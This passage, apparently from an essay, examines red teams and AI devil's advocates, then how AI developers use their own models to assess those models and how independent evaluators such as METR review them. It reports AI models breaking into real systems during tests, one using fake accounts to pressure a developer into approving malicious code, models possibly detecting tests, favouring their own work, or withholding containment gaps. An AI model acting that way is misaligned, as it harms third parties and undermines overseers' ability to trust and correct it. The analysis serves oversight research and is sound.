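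President Obama later said he had found the discussion of probabilities confusing and had treated the question as about 50-50. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who analysed the episode in 2015, argue that advisers can always reduce such a range to a single figure, and that doing so would have been clearer.

The right figure depends on how much evidence the advisers share. The simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is about 69%. If each adviser had instead started from even odds and seen entirely separate evidence, it would be correct to multiply their odds:

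(40 ÷ 60) × (60 ÷ 40) × (80 ÷ 20) × (95 ÷ 5) = 76

Odds of 76 to 1 mean a chance of about 99%. But the advisers were all working from largely the same intelligence, so an estimate near the average was much more reasonable. Morell attributed the differences partly to experience, since people who had lived through the failure over Iraq's weapons were more cautious about a circumstantial case.

Bin Laden was in the compound, and US forces killed him there in May. That outcome is only weak evidence that the red team, which put the probability at 40%, had worse judgement than someone who said 95%. The higher estimate gave the outcome 2.4 times the probability that the lower one did. If he had not been there, the ratio would have been 12 to 1 in the red team's favour. Only a record of many such estimates could show whether red teams are usually too cautious.

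Cases also become famous because of how they ended, so Team B and Abbottabad can't show how often red teams help. Team B does show that choosing challengers for their opinions can go wrong, and Abbottabad shows that a challenge can leave a decision-maker with one more estimate and no way to combine it with the others.

### Giving the role to an AI

An AI devil's advocate costs little, and no employee has to risk annoying a manager. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group saw a statistical model's prediction. In most groups, GPT-3.5 challenged either that prediction or the majority's view, only with questions at the start or throughout the discussion.

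Groups were more accurate when the chatbot argued against the prediction throughout, but only by 0.135 standard deviations (*p* = .047). The other three versions did not significantly improve accuracy. If none of the four had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one *p*-value below .05. People whose chatbot argued throughout gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, although their groups were the most accurate.

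*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI in an experiment where 140 people sorted short news items into categories. They first decided alone, then got help from a model that was right either 90% or 65% of the time. The AI recommended an answer, set out evidence for and against every option, or argued against whatever the person had chosen.

With the better model, people were most accurate when it recommended an answer. With the worse model, people made fewer mistakes with a devil's advocate than with a recommendation when the model was wrong, but more when it was right. They did significantly better with evidence on every option than with the devil's advocate.

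The largest gain came from an AI that didn't know the facts of the case. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three were asked to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the other two lacked, so they had to pool it to find the right candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 could read the chat but not the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members, or argue for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly.

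| Help from the AI | Groups that agreed on the right candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) |

Córdova and colleagues call this a medium-sized effect. They did not test the three kinds of message separately, so the summaries or the prompts may have produced most of it. The task also had a right answer that the group could reach by sharing what it knew, whereas a committee deciding whether to merge two wards may share everything it knows and still be wrong.

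*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI can make it easier for junior staff to disagree. Each of the 24 groups had one "junior" and three "seniors". Counterarguments from an AI improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. When juniors could also pass objections through the AI anonymously, they took part more but felt less safe. The study was not designed to measure whether the groups made better decisions.

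### When the adviser and the challenger are both AIs

None of these experiments took a chatbot's advice and compared challenges to it from the same chatbot, a different chatbot and a person, but their designs still bear on how independent an AI challenger is. In the reoffending experiment, a statistical model made the prediction and GPT-3.5 generated the objections, so the two probably made somewhat different mistakes. In the news experiment, the same model produced both the advice and the objections. It highlighted the words that its own calculations counted against the person's answer, so if it had misjudged a word, the objection could repeat the error. Córdova's facilitator had no ratings to misread and no recommendation to defend. A chatbot that has already recommended a pump lacks that kind of independence.

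Telling a chatbot to disagree changes its task but gives it no new information, so correlated errors can survive a vigorous challenge. The chatbot may also do the task badly. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), language models assigned to defend a political statement sometimes dropped the role, or argued the other side, when the facts contradicted the statement. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) links excessive agreeableness between AIs to debates that end in agreement before they reach the right answer. In a small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI reviewed critiques of a research paper written by people and by itself. It raised several concerns about the human critiques and none about its own. The human critiques may have been worse, but the result is consistent with the self-preference found in larger experiments.

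In Nemeth's first experiment, the role-player argued as well as the sincere dissenter but had less effect. An AI challenger may have the same problem, because a manager who has just typed "now argue against this" knows that it is objecting on request. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests that AI may be a good substitute for people in this role because they sometimes struggle to argue for what they don't believe, but Nemeth's result casts doubt on whether better arguments would be enough. It may be better to give another model the evidence without the recommendation and ask what it would choose, because if it disagrees, it won't be doing so on request.

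### Exposing assumptions

Practitioners can reply that average accuracy is the wrong test. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* argues that structured techniques are valuable for what they make visible. A commander who can see the assumptions behind an estimate can judge how far to rely on it. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard handbook, also argue that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a known weakness in human thinking and appears to work. Face validity is a reason to try a technique, but many sensible-looking remedies turn out not to work.

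The argument about assumptions is stronger. Suppose a hospital would approve 100 plans, two of which contain a disastrous assumption. A red team catches one of the two and wrongly blocks five sound plans. The share of correct decisions falls from 98% to 94%, but the hospital may be much better off if one disaster does more harm than five missed opportunities. An accuracy score that weights all mistakes equally would not reflect this benefit.

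But researchers can also measure whether a method exposes assumptions. Schweiger and his colleagues did so in 1986 and found that organised conflict did better. Researchers still don't know how often a red team finds an assumption that is both false and important, how often it raises a false alarm, or whether the decision-maker acts on what it finds.

### A trial of red teams

A large hospital group or government department could find out by randomising the reviews it already carries out. Before each review, someone outside the process would put one serious false assumption into a copy of an AI-drafted plan, and would remove it before anybody acted on the plan. Each plan would then go at random to one of five kinds of reviewer, all with the same number of working hours:

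- the plan's own team, checking its work again
- a colleague assigned to play devil's advocate
- a separate team with the raw evidence and its own statement of the question
- the AI that drafted the plan
- an equally capable AI from another developer

The trial would need about 160 plans in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of planted assumptions that reviewers find, and more if each person reviewed many plans. It would also have to count objections that would have stopped sound plans. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so every reviewer should also give probabilities for outcomes the organisation will know within a year, such as whether a project will finish on budget.

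If the separate team found clearly more of the false assumptions than the plan's own team in the same time, without many more false alarms, the practitioners would be right about what red teams are for. If its probability estimates were also more accurate, they would no longer need to set accuracy aside. If the AI that drafted the plan did as well as the separate team, including on mistakes nobody had planted, there would be much less reason to pay for a separate team.

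## Who checks when AI developers use their models to assess those models?

AI developers increasingly use models to help decide whether a new model is safe to use. Sometimes they use the new model itself. An unnoticed flaw could then affect both the model's behaviour and the evidence about it, just as a chatbot's misreading can affect both its advice and its endorsement of that advice.

### Models that take part in their own assessment

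Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes its abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it. Anthropic's cards also describe automated audits, in which one Claude model holds test conversations with the new model and another grades the transcripts.

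Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose little danger. In August 2026 Anthropic also asked Claude about the overall argument, and the report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". People can check any gap that Claude points out, but its approval deserves less weight, because Claude would be endorsing itself and researchers have measured self-preference in models.

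Anthropic also uses its models to measure how much of its research they do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but it is probably less circular than it sounds. If the raters often credited Claude with work that people had led, they should have done so in February too, and that month's figure would have been well above 1%. This reasoning holds only if the raters and the type of work stayed much the same over those six months. People could check the ratings by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

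At OpenAI, models test the barriers that are supposed to contain them. The company warned in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its strongest models continually test the containment around its training systems. Engineers can reproduce and fix a gap that a model reports, but if it reports nothing, the barriers may be sound, or the model may have missed a gap or chosen not to report one. Engineers could plant known gaps to measure how reliably the models report them.

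### Why developers use models as checkers

There is often more material than people can review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them through an agentic search, in which an AI agent scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident that the search missed. It was in a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, which staff came across in August while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator.

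Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, one person working full time would have needed about 77 years to do that review.

The new search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Four incidents are a small test, because a search that catches only half of such cases has about a 6% chance of finding all four. If people read a random sample of 3,000 transcripts that Claude had cleared and found them all harmless, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed incidents would still be 0.1%, or about 9,000 transcripts. Planting incidents would give a better idea of how many real ones Claude overlooks.

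Developers also use models because they are fast and, at some tasks, better than most staff. A leading model could find some weaknesses in a test environment that most engineers would miss. A developer that used only people and weaker models to test its containment might therefore miss the gaps that its strongest model could use.

### Lines of evidence that overlap

Anthropic's main protection against an error in any one assessment is to use several lines of evidence that it considers largely independent. In the August report, it gives four reasons to doubt that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed:

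- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the particular way it trained these models
- its alignment assessment, which looks for signs of misalignment in the models themselves

As with circular reporting, reasons that share a source give less support than they seem to, and Anthropic's experience with earlier models probably overlaps with its alignment assessment. If Anthropic trusts its earlier models mainly because of similar assessments, any misalignment those assessments can't detect would have gone unnoticed in the earlier models too.

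Ordinary use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used those failures to build new tests. But people discover such failures only after they have started using the model, which is acceptable for minor failures but not for catastrophic ones.

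### What outside reviewers added

Anthropic was assembling the transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between March and November 2026.

| Month | Subject | What METR worked from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low but not negligible |
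| May | Models that automate research, as of February | The report and non-public materials | Report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk |
| October | Misalignment, as of July | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November | Models that automate research, as of July | Private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold may already have been crossed |

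METR mostly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed about the reasons. In March 2026, METR doubted that the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise tests. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought it might have missed more. Its reviewers said they would have been less confident in their conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By May, METR was questioning whether Anthropic's February report supported its conclusion at all.

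The October review shows why the reasons for a low risk estimate matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

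If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, that reassurance weakens as they become more capable. Anthropic would then need better evidence about its models' aims, and the reviewers found the report inadequate on that point. However, they had only the report, so they could find weaknesses in its reasoning but could not check much of the evidence behind it.

Other outsiders ran their own tests. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press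 a real developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside the institute's own report. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they had tested. But XenoSpectrum notes that they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. If the models had detected the tests, the better results might not carry over to real work. A reader with only one of the reports could easily have missed this uncertainty.

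### A doubling that the public could not check

Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

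METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR carried out its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

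The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, especially for anyone who worries that AI is already advancing too quickly. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what kinds of evidence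 were missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to rely on METR's choice between them without a record of how often its past judgements of this kind were right.

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR therefore probably used Claude to analyse data about Claude, so its work may also be slightly circular. This need not matter much for a calculation that someone can rerun with other tools, but it matters more if a model summarises interviews or decides which documents are relevant.

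### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

The best evidence on how an auditor's position affects audit results comes from an experiment with factories in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

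The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the trial changed four things:

1. The organisers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to some plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

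Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to some auditors being more honest than others. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

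The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much payment mattered compared with random assignment or the repeat measurements. Pollution is also much easier to measure than misalignment. The engineers could take a second reading from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about what a model's behaviour means. The conflict of interest is therefore more worrying for AI, because a friendly evaluator has more room to interpret the evidence generously without writing anything false.

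ProPublica has reported on a similar arrangement in US government computing, where cloud companies pay the firms that assess the security of their services. The reporting shows that the conflict of interest exists outside Gujarat, but it lacks the comparison group needed to measure how much the payments change what assessors write.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR avoids the most obvious problem in the Gujarat case, where companies paid their own auditors. It is funded mainly by donations, accepts no money from AI companies, and turns down donations from employees of the leading developers. But it does accept substantial free computing power from developers, which is worth less to an auditor than a fee but would be expensive to replace.

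Developers still choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements, and rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is a sensible choice by those criteria, and Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. But Anthropic wrote and applied the criteria itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed over a more demanding evaluator.

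Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback. Under a newer arrangement that the company announced that month, METR staff get access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report on the agreement, says the team has six people and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The November redactions show how much a developer can still withhold without a veto.

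Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

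The comparison with banks seems too generous. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas the plants in Gujarat presumably cleaned up because accurate reports went to a regulator that could punish them. But an evaluator without power can still supply information, and METR doesn't seem to simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. It found one report inadequately supported in May and another in October. Readers can't rule out that friendship softened those verdicts, but both were still critical.

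One remedy is to let outsiders judge the evaluator's work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. She says that publishing only a high-level verdict would make it hard to tell whether an evaluator had investigated well, and easier for companies to hire overly friendly ones. Her own team's practice falls somewhat short of this. When METR investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

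### The case for leaving it to insiders

Developers can reply that outsiders know too little. An engineer who built a test knows which results were flukes, what the team tried first and why it dropped some of the data. An outside reviewer has to learn this from the people being reviewed. METR's November assessment took about half a person-year, which is little compared with the work of the company it was studying. The meaning of the lower estimate of 1.4, for example, remains unclear. It could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

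Cotra accepts part of this argument. She thinks that developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators would do better to investigate open questions than to check a company's claims one by one. That requires more access, which only the developer can currently give. An evaluator who wants access again next year therefore has a reason to soften criticism, even if the developer isn't paying for the evaluation.

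An evaluator who spends a year in the company's office will understand the tests much better, but may also come to share the staff's assumptions about which risks matter. One way to limit this, based on the repeat measurements in Gujarat, is to have a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, redo a random part of the first one's work with the same confidential evidence. The public would find out how often the two reach the same conclusion, and competitors would learn nothing from it. But if both evaluators used the developer's model to sort the evidence, they could agree because they had missed the same documents.
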